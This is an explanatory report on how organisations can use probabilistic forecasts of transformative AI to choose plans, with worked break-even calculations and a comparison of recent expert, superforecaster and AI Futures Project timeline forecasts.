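# Using forecasts of transformative AI to plan strategy and to choose forecasting research

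## What a forecast of transformative AI says, and the two uses made of it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will. Governments, foundations, research groups and companies still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for it, whom to hire and which policies to support. Forecasts, which usually attach probabilities to dates, can help them. An organisation can use a forecast to choose a plan. It can also use the plan to decide which questions forecasters should study next.

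### Transformative AI and AGI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Its rough definition is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under its more detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that AI can do, without human help, everything scientists do in developing the technology that drives such a transition. The second is that AI can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016. The third is that an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

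Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The term describes what a system can do, whereas "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world, so a system can meet one definition and not the other. AI that sped up a few important sciences might transform the world while lacking many human abilities, which is why Karnofsky wanted the broader term. Conversely, regulation or slow adoption could delay the effects of a very capable system for years.

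Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people underestimated the change he meant, taking it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature. To show its scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. He added that by 1810 the effects of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed, although most of them had yet to happen. A date for transformative AI can likewise mark when the change becomes locked in, decades before it is complete.

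*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019; published in *Futures* in 2022) divides transformative AI into three levels, according to how broad and how extreme the change is. At every level the change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The middle level, called transformative AI, changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also shifts the long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's transformative AI is therefore the radical level, not the middle level of the same name. In this report, "transformative AI" without a qualifier has Karnofsky's meaning.

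The choice of level can move a forecast by decades. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used a lower bar, AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. They surveyed people attending three AI conferences in 2018. Without using the term "transformative AI", they asked when AI systems would together be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent expected even odds of this within 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%.

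Planners have reason to choose a threshold for transformative AI based on the decision they face. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the point at which AI begins to change civilisation dramatically, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress. Many plans need to produce results before that point, and those that mature later are likely to be disrupted. AGI, as someone else defines it, may arrive well before or after that point.

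### Timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. The usual way to write one down is cumulatively, as the chance that the event has happened by the end of each year. Here are two invented forecasts for the same event:

| By the end of | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12% | 1% |
| 2030 | 25% | 5% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
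| 2040 | 65% | 90% |
| 2050 | 80% | 99% |

Subtracting one row from the next gives the chance that the event happens between those two dates, so Forecast A gives a 25% chance that it happens from 2031 to 2035. The remaining 20% at the bottom of that column is the chance that it happens after 2050 or never.

Both forecasts have a median of 2035, so they look identical if only the median is reported, but they pose very different planning problems. Under A, there is a one in four chance that any project needing more than about four years will finish too late, and a one in five chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2050. Under B, a planner can mostly ignore both possibilities.

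Real forecasts look more like A. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, but Kokotajlo puts only a 27% chance on arrival by then. The median is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Ord thinks it would clearly be a mistake to plan only for the next term because it is the most likely.

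Confusing one summary statistic with another can mislead readers about how much a forecast has changed. When the group behind *AI 2027* released a new model, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that some of them had compared the modal year of the old forecast with the new model's result when every parameter was set to its median. Kokotajlo's median had moved, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but the newspapers' comparison mixed that change with a switch from one statistic to another.

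*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends giving at least two points of the distribution. It summarises a large 2023 survey by saying that AI researchers think full automation of tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Even these two points don't show how much the researchers disagree. For 2048, a quarter of the respondents put the chance below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

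### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event supposing that another happens, or that somebody adopts a policy. Suppose the forecaster behind Forecast A thinks there is a 25% chance that governments will agree to cap the computing power used to train AI. She can then split her forecast in two:

| By the end of | If governments agree the cap | If they do not | Overall |
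|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 2035 | 32% | 56% | 50% |
| 2040 | 50% | 70% | 65% |

The overall figure is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. For 2030 that is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%. An organisation that lobbies for the cap learns more from the middle columns than from the last, but it should not read the gap of 20 percentage points as the effect of the cap. Governments might agree to a cap mostly in worlds where AI was progressing slowly anyway, in which case part of the gap would exist without the cap. To estimate the effect of a policy, a forecaster has to ask about that effect specifically.

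Overlooking the condition is an easy mistake with published figures. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Supposing that they do, the median year was 2050. The unconditional chance by 2050 is then roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it reaches one half only later. (The multiplication is approximate, since the two medians come from separate questions.)

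Conditional forecasts can also separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked economists and other groups how likely each was. They then asked for forecasts of the US economy, first overall and then assuming each scenario. Under rapid progress, economists expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, down from 62% now. Respondents disagreed widely about the long-run economy, mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would progress.

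### Where the probabilities come from

Forecasters have five main ways of arriving at such numbers, and many forecasts mix them.

- Expert surveys put the same questions to many researchers, typically asking each for a few pairs of year and probability, to which analysts fit a curve before combining the answers.
- Trend extrapolation extends a measured quantity until it reaches a threshold; one method in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extends the growing uplift that AI gives to coding work until it reaches 20-fold, the level its authors associate with an automated coder.
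- Models represent the causes of progress and how they interact, and modellers run them many times with different assumptions to get a spread of dates.
- Panels return to the same people repeatedly, often pairing experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments.
- Prediction platforms such as Metaculus let members of the public forecast the questions they choose and combine the results.

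None of these has a track record on this question, because transformative AI has not happened yet. Karnofsky complained that most survey respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting near-term current events, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that this skill may not carry over to novel events decades away. Modellers also adjust their own models' output. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, puts his median for an automated coder about a year and a half later than his model's median.

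### From a forecast to a decision

A decision has three parts: the options, the possible states of the world, and a payoff for each option in each state. Take a foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety. Its quick plan is to pay for testing and policy advice that people can use at once. Its slow plan is to fund doctorates and a new research institute. The states are that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, or that it arrives later or never. The foundation scores each outcome on a scale of its own:

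| | Arrives by the end of 2030 | Arrives later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Quick plan | 100 | 30 |
| Slow plan | 20 | 50 |

A plan's expected value is the sum of its payoffs in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. With Forecast A, the chance of early arrival is 25%, so the quick plan is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 30 = 47.5 and the slow plan 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 50 = 42.5. The foundation should choose the quick plan. Forecast B has the same median, but the chance of early arrival is 5%, so the quick plan is worth 33.5 and the slow plan 48.5, and the foundation should choose the slow plan.

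The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and both the probabilities and the payoffs are guesses. Some planners distrust the probabilities so much that they prefer to work from scenarios, but the two can be used together. A framework Gruetzemacher proposed in 2019, for example, combines scenario mapping with forecasts based on people's judgement. Planners can also wait for the uncertainty to clear, an option with its own payoffs. Ord expects those payoffs to be poor because he thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only blunt responses remain.

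### Two uses, and the loop between them

The first use of a forecast is to choose between the quick plan and the slow plan. In a real case, Karnofsky's post put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and he wrote that this view was important to giving AI risk as high a priority as Open Philanthropy planned to. A modest chance of a very large change within that period was enough, so he did not need a median.

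The second use is to decide what forecasters should study. The hypothetical foundation would gain from knowing whether the chance of arrival by 2030 is nearer 25% or 5%, because its choice depends on that and not on whether the chance by 2050 is 80% or 99%, however interesting the latter question may be. Forecasters left to themselves have no particular reason to pick the first question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) says that the popular questions on forecasting platforms often matter more in themselves than as signs of something else. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) goes further and argues that forecasting tournaments are misaligned with the goal of producing forecasts of existential risk that people can act on.

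The order in which the effects of AI appear may be more useful to forecast than the date. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* compares several possible orders. If AI changes little until a sudden breakthrough produces extremely advanced systems, preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. If AI first speeds up the whole economy, it will be a much larger political issue by the time AGI arrives, and plans that need serious political will become more realistic. The article concludes that understanding this order would guide action at least as much as understanding timelines, and that it has received much less explicit attention. It uses illustrative paths and doesn't estimate how likely each one is, but it rightly starts from what people would do differently and uses that to work out what they need to know.

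The two uses form a loop. A plan shows which uncertainties matter to it, research on those uncertainties changes the probabilities, and the new probabilities may change the plan, which makes different uncertainties matter. For example, a foundation that switched to funding doctorates would next want to know which skills will still be scarce when the students finish, which hardly mattered when it was funding tests and policy advice. Open Philanthropy completed part of this loop in 2016, when it gave AI higher priority because of the forecast and also worked to refine its view of timelines, through a survey of the forecasting literature and a study of how past long-range predictions about technology had turned out. It later funded the studies by Karger and colleagues and by McCaslin and colleagues. The value of the loop depends on research changing decisions, but the post could not show whether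 any of this research later changed a grant.

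## Checking whether the arrival date matters to the decision

Before looking at what forecasters think, a foundation can write down its options and what each would achieve, then work out how likely early arrival would have to be for its choice to change. If it starts from a forecast instead, it can spend months arguing over whether the median should be 2032 or 2036, and then find that it would have made the same grants either way.

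### Writing the decision down

The options should be things the organisation could actually start doing, such as advertising a post or signing a lease. "Take AI seriously" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether the organisation had done it. Each option also needs a rough date by which it pays off, because AI counts as early if it arrives before then. The cut-off is about five years for someone considering a five-year doctorate, and eighteen months for a software project that takes that long.

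The decision has a deadline too. If the board has to vote in March, a forecasting study that finishes in June cannot inform the vote.

All this is worth doing before anyone looks at a forecast, because people who already know the forecast can easily adjust their guesses about the payoffs until the plan they like comes out ahead. Guesses made beforehand may be no more accurate, but the forecast has not influenced them.

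### The break-even probability

Suppose that a foundation can either spend its whole budget within three years or spread it over fifteen. It counts transformative AI as early if it arrives within five years, and it scores the outcomes like this:

| | Arrives within five years | Arrives later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year plan | 10 | 5 |
| Fifteen-year plan | 4 | 8 |

If AI arrives early, the three-year plan is already finished, while the fifteen-year plan has spent at most a third of its budget. If AI arrives later, the fifteen-year plan does better because there has been time to train people and build institutions. The scores should also reflect leverage, meaning how much a unit of effort achieves in one scenario compared with others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering leverage alongside the probability of each scenario.

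Let p be the probability of early arrival. The expected values are:

- three-year plan: 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p
- fifteen-year plan: 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p

The two plans are equally good when 5 + 5p = 8 − 4p, so 9p = 3 and p = 1/3. This is the break-even probability of early arrival. The foundation should choose the three-year plan if the probability is higher than this, and the fifteen-year plan if it is lower.

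| Probability of early arrival | Three-year plan | Fifteen-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.25 | 7.80 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 7.00 |
| 33⅓% | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 50% | 7.50 | 6.00 |

Forecasts of 5% and 25% differ by a factor of five, but the foundation should spread its spending in both cases. If every credible forecast lies between those two, the board can stop discussing dates. Whether the two forecasts lead to the same choice depends on the payoffs. For the foundation choosing between the quick plan and the slow plan, the break-even probability was 20%, so they led to different choices.

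A board that cannot agree on four separate scores can still choose a plan if it agrees on how much worse one mistake is than the other. The fifteen-year plan scores 6 points lower than the three-year plan if AI arrives early and 3 points higher if it arrives late. Wrongly choosing the fifteen-year plan is therefore twice as bad as wrongly choosing the three-year plan, and that ratio is enough to set the break-even probability of early arrival at 3 / (3 + 6), or one third. At a 40% probability, the foundation should choose the three-year plan, even though early arrival is less likely than not.

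The payoffs need as much scrutiny as the forecast. If the fifteen-year plan scores 6 rather than 8 after a late arrival, the break-even probability falls to one in seven, or about 14%, and the forecasts of 5% and 25% now lead to different plans. If one plan scores higher in both columns, there is no break-even probability and the date doesn't affect the choice.

### Which decisions depend on the date

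Long training is an obvious example of a decision that the arrival date could change. In his Forethought essay, Ord lists doctorates, books, new research fields and careers inside large organisations among the things that pay off only after several years. The chance that transformative AI arrives first can still reduce their value only modestly. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This reduction matters to his choice only if some faster project is worth more than 80% as much as the book would otherwise have been. When the option that someone would choose without considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time once they are considered.

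The arrival date matters to a hiring decision when candidates need different amounts of time before they can contribute. Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, contrasts a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study with an experienced person who can contribute now but has little room to improve. The date also matters when signing a ten-year lease, unless the lease has a break clause. If the tenant can leave cheaply after three years, forecasts for later years hardly matter at signing.

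Whether to pursue legislation depends on the arrival date because legislation is slow. Advocates must usually win over the public and then legislators, and regulators need more time to write and enforce rules. If very capable AI is five years away, a company already working on it will probably build it, and an advocate may achieve more by dealing with those companies directly. If it is fifteen years away, a law has time to take effect, and more companies and governments are likely to be trying to build it.

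For technical research agendas, the ratio between two timelines matters more than the number of years between them. In a comment on Brundage (2022), *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, an AI safety researcher said that with five years left, they would scale up the best existing approaches despite their flaws. With ten, they would prioritize conceptual progress that others could scale up later, and with twenty, they would focus on clarifying the problems and mentoring new people. The difference between five and ten years is therefore very relevant, much more so than the difference between twenty and twenty-five.

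The arrival date matters least for policies that people would want under any date or could easily reverse. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls some of his proposals "no regret" actions in *Import AI 405*. He had argued for independent testing of AI systems, closer monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at AI developers. All of these would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

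### Brundage's case against refining the date

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI when he wrote his essay, thinks most actions are like Clark's. He accepts that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but within a more reasonable range he thinks the right actions are mostly the same. They include better risk assessment, more coordination between developers, serious regulation, basic safety research, and getting competent people into companies and governments. In about a decade of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped much.

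Several people who replied to Brundage objected that he had described the actions too broadly. One agreed that the broad goals hardly depend on the date, but said that many specific actions do, and that "it all depends on AI timelines" came up about once a week in conversations about careers and community-building. Both sides can be right, because an action that belongs in every plan adds the same value to each and so cancels out when the foundation compares them. The date then matters only for the remaining choices, such as whether to hire a lobbyist for two years or endow a policy school.

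The decisions that do depend on the date may be important. Clark worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case his no-regret actions would almost certainly be insufficient. The extra steps he considered can do harm if the date is wrong. For example, dramatising an imminent misuse of AI may win policymakers' attention, but they may ignore later warnings if the misuse doesn't happen.

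Brundage also argues that knowing a date in advance is less useful than it sounds. He draws on David Collingridge's dilemma that many attempts to govern a technology come either too early, when people know too little about it, or too late, when it has become hard to change. Collingridge's answer was to proceed in steps, with reversible policies. Forecasting is another possible answer, since it provides some of the missing information earlier. But Brundage recalls that he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, and that this did not help them prepare very much. People still had to coordinate with other organisations and study each system once it existed, including risks that he thinks nobody could have anticipated.

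His experience is good evidence that a correct forecast cannot replace the work that follows, but it comes from one organisation. The arrival date also still matters to Collingridge's method. Suppose that trying a rule, watching its effects and revising it takes two years. If AI arrives in fifteen years, there is time for seven rounds. If it arrives in five, there is time for only two, so the first version of the rule has to get more right.

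Carl Shulman, who also commented on Brundage's essay, pointed to very expensive projects such as funding a preferred AI laboratory or spending heavily on politics. If a result is useful only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles what a funder should be willing to pay for the result. Suppose it would be worth $500 million if AGI arrives in time and nothing otherwise. The funder should then pay up to $50 million if the probability is 10%, and up to $100 million if it is 20%, so an $80 million proposal is worth funding only at the higher probability. When a funder is deciding how much to spend, any change in the probability changes the most it should pay, even if the change crosses no threshold set beforehand. Brundage agreed that such projects could be more sensitive to the date than the policy work he had in mind, and said he would mention them prominently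 if he rewrote the essay.

Brundage later changed his mind about forecasting. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he still describes many of the right policies as fairly independent of the exact timeline, but he now thinks that most policymakers will not act unless they see the situation as urgent, and that somebody has to explain credibly why it is urgent, if it is. He has given up his earlier essay's claim that most of the persuading was already done and that slightly better evidence would not move people who remained unconvinced. A forecast can therefore be worth producing to persuade others even when it would not change the plan of the organisation that pays for it.

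Whether the claim that Brundage kept holds depends largely on what counts as a reasonable range of dates. His example in 2022 was that AGI would probably come this century but probably not in the next few years. A foundation with a break-even probability of one third could spread its spending across most of that range. Kokotajlo's current median of 2030 implies at least even odds within five years, while Ord's figure is one in five, so their forecasts fall on opposite sides of one third. They are forecasting different levels of AI, so they may disagree more or less than the figures suggest. Still, the foundation can't assume that its plan is safe whichever of them is right.

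### Strong interventions and small updates

Some campaigners for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development go further than Brundage. They argue that a strong intervention should not depend on every small change in a forecast, and that a plan which does is probably too fragile to be worth choosing. They think the risk is already so high that a pause would be right even if AI progressed faster than expected. They also say that people make the mistake of abandoning a project that would have its greatest effect in, say, 2029, then spending months looking for a faster one and ending up with something worse. In their view, these people forget that the first project would have done some good before 2029, and that AGI may arrive after the median date.

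The break-even arithmetic supports the claim that small updates matter little. The three-year plan is better than the fifteen-year plan by 9p − 3 points, so raising p from 32% to 35% changes which plan the foundation should choose, but switching gains it only 0.15 points. Raising p from 5% to 50% also changes the choice, and switching then gains 1.5 points, ten times as much. An organisation whose forecast is close to its break-even probability has less reason to worry about the choice, because the two plans are then almost equally good.

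However, a plan can be insensitive to the arrival date and still be a poor choice. If the foundation could also choose a plan that scores 6 whether AI arrives early or late, no forecast would change that plan's value. But it would never be the best choice, because the better of the other two plans is always worth at least 6.67. Anyone who recommends a plan for its robustness should therefore also show that it achieves enough.

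Campaigners who share a goal can disagree about tactics partly because they disagree about how much time is left. For example, some supporters of an AI pause think street protests and local organising take too long, and would rather try to go viral on social media. Others answer that organising does good along the way and also attracts attention online.

Which updates matter depends on the break-even probability. One person who replied to Brundage cared whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or more than 10%, but much less whether it was one third or two thirds. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to work on AI risk at all, if a chance of a few per cent is enough to justify the work. An organisation that would change its plan at 50% needs to know instead whether the chance is one third or two thirds.

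### Dates and alignment research

Wentworth makes a narrower argument about alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He estimates that, at any given time, researchers could implement, test and deploy their best current idea within about eighteen months. If AGI is further away than that, he argues, they should look for better ideas and improve their understanding, and it makes little difference whether they have ten years or a hundred. He puts the corresponding threshold for recruiting and training people at about five years.

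*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* mostly accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion. The two are consistent because Wentworth's limits determine which part of a forecast matters to researchers, and the probability in that part may not be close to zero. Wentworth wrote in the discussion under his post that dates matter if there is a nontrivial probability of takeoff within about eighteen months. In 2022 most forecasters were very confident that there was not. Kokotajlo now gives a 10% chance of AI matching top human experts within a year, according to Ord's Forethought essay, and Ord's own forecast for transformative AI implies about 10% within three years. On Wentworth's reasoning, a research group now has to ask whether 10% is enough to make it stop looking for better ideas and start deploying the ones it has.

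Daniel Paleka objected that the date is a clue to what the first dangerous systems will look like. Systems that arrive within ten years will probably resemble today's models, but methods for understanding those models might fail completely on a later design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but said that researchers should forecast it directly. Adam Jermyn replied that the date is still evidence about the design. If the world lost the ability to make chips, for example, AGI would take longer to arrive, and developers would have more time to discover a different design. Wentworth and Jermyn both seem right, so researchers should forecast the design and use the date as evidence. The break-even method also works for this question, with "the first dangerous systems resemble today's" in place of "AI arrives early".

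A short timeline also doesn't automatically rule out slow research. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that work on an unfinished agenda makes it easier to hand over to AI-assisted researchers, or to AI systems that can do research themselves. If Nesov is right, slow research is worth more after an early arrival than it first appears. Raising the fifteen-year plan's score in the early-arrival column from 4 to 7 would lift the foundation's break-even probability from one third to one half. The higher score would be justified only if those AI systems were capable and trustworthy enough to continue the work.

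Zach Stein-Perlman warned that readers would slide from "dates are mostly irrelevant to alignment research" to "dates are mostly irrelevant". He believed that people in AI policy find timelines quite relevant and use them to set priorities. When Wentworth asked which decisions he meant, another reader, Steven Byrnes, pointed to Shulman's comments on expensive projects. Wentworth was not persuaded. He thought that if someone bought up the supply of advanced chips, manufacturers would increase production in about two years and new firms would enter the market in about five, so the purchase would make sense only if AGI were very close. By that argument, the decision still depends on the forecast for the next five years. Stein-Perlman gave no examples of his own, so his claim about policy workers is only an impression, but it is plausible because legislation is slow.

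### Decisions in other fields

People who work on other causes often say they don't know how to use these estimates. AGI timelines don't affect the daily work of someone at a malaria charity who makes bednet distribution more efficient. A net starts protecting people soon after it reaches them, so distributing it is worthwhile whether AI arrives early or late. The charity does follow progress on vaccines, gene drives and insecticides, which could change what it should distribute. Others ignore AGI deliberately, because they think somebody should prepare for a future in which it doesn't arrive.

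The difficulty is greater for people who want to use the forecasts. One effective altruism community builder knew which questions the forecasts raised and how the answers would change the strategy, but could not get those answers from the dates alone.

A medical research funder could try a rule from Shulman's comments on Brundage. If the median date for AGI is twenty years away, a technology that needs thirty years to have its effect is less than half as important as it would otherwise be, because AGI will probably arrive first. The rule assumes that the technology is worth nothing once AGI exists. That would be roughly true of a malaria vaccine if AI could quickly develop a better one, but not if people kept catching malaria for decades after AGI arrived. To fill in that column of the table, the funder needs a forecast of what AI will do to malaria, which a timeline forecast does not include.

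## Choosing, translating and combining forecasts

To choose between the three-year plan and the fifteen-year plan, the foundation needs an estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Few published forecasts give one directly. Forecasters made their predictions in different months and about different levels of AI, and often assumed that nobody would slow development. The foundation therefore has to decide which event it cares about, convert each forecast into a forecast of that event, judge how much to trust each forecaster, and combine the results.

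### Matching the event to the decision

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord lists 14 common errors, and one of them is using the same words to forecast very different things. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates six events that people may mean:

- the development of a system with particular capabilities
- an effect on the physical world
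- the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- AI taking over AI research
- AI systems visibly taking charge
- human extinction

A foundation that pays for policy advice should probably plan around the point of no return, because the advice is useless afterwards. A foundation that retrains workers should plan around effects on the economy, which could come before or after that point.

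Ord plans around civilisational change, such as a doubling of the rate of technological progress. For his own forecast in *Broad Timelines*, he also requires that the AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. A reader objected that people would argue for years about whether this had happened. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. A date for AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs is easier to check, but the planner must work out how that date relates to the real deadline. The forecast may also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans for legal reasons. Ord's vague definition suits a planner's own target, but forecasters who want others to score their forecasts still need precise definitions, so planners must translate between the two.

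Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it existed. Wording also affects forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey that asked two questions intended to be logically equivalent. The median researcher gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 45 years, but gave the same chance of AI outperforming humans at all jobs only within 120 years.

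### The current forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, focuses on forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group's August forecast was about an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

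The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from repeated surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have published at the main AI conferences.

| Forecasters and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
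| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Three members of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) | Automated Coder, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
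| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, on the same condition | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Full automation of tasks or occupations | 20% by 2048, 80% by 2103 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI, in his sense | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

Public forecasts have also changed a lot. The average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years, according to an 80,000 Hours chart that Ord reproduces. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI even sooner. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, now expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years.

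Some of the spread arises because these forecasts were made at different times. The LEAP panel answered in the spring. On 5 November METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported on the pace of work at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues cite this report as the largest reason for their new forecast dates. The LEAP experts had not seen it, so a planner should not treat the whole gap between the two groups as disagreement about the same evidence.

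Even people who have read the report disagree. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a possibility.

### A worked translation

To remove the condition from the LEAP dates, the foundation can multiply each figure by the 80% chance that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists:

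| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. If the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057. The unconditional median is therefore about seven years later than the panel's headline year.

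The multiplication is only approximate because the two medians may belong to different experts. Here is an invented panel of three:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Second expert | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third expert | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, as it does for the real panel, but the median expert here puts the overall chance at 20%. The two methods would agree if the experts ranked in the same order, from most to least confident, on each question. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers together before taking the median.

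The forecast is also about what panellists will say about AGI, which may differ from whether AGI exists. They could take years to agree that a system has met the definition. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a related confusion in an earlier wave. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 best matched a given scenario, and had reported their average answer, 23%, as the probability of the scenario. An expert might give that answer because she sees a 23% chance that everyone will pick the scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. She might also give it because she is certain that 23% of the panel will pick the scenario, in which case she sees no chance that most of the panel will. The institute changed the wording of its report after the criticism.

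The last step is to convert the AGI forecast into a forecast of transformative AI. One way to do this could be to add a delay. Ord suggests in the interview that a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience and trust that senior work requires. A five-year delay would move the 20% chance from 2039 to 2044.

But the LEAP panel has also answered a question much closer to the foundation's. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Level 9 is the nearest match to Karnofsky's bar, so the two levels together imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. This comparison mixes averages with medians, and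 a better one might not show the same gap. Still, it suggests that many experts think AI could transform society before it outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. If so, a planner who added a delay to the AGI date to estimate when transformative AI will arrive would be adjusting it in the wrong direction.

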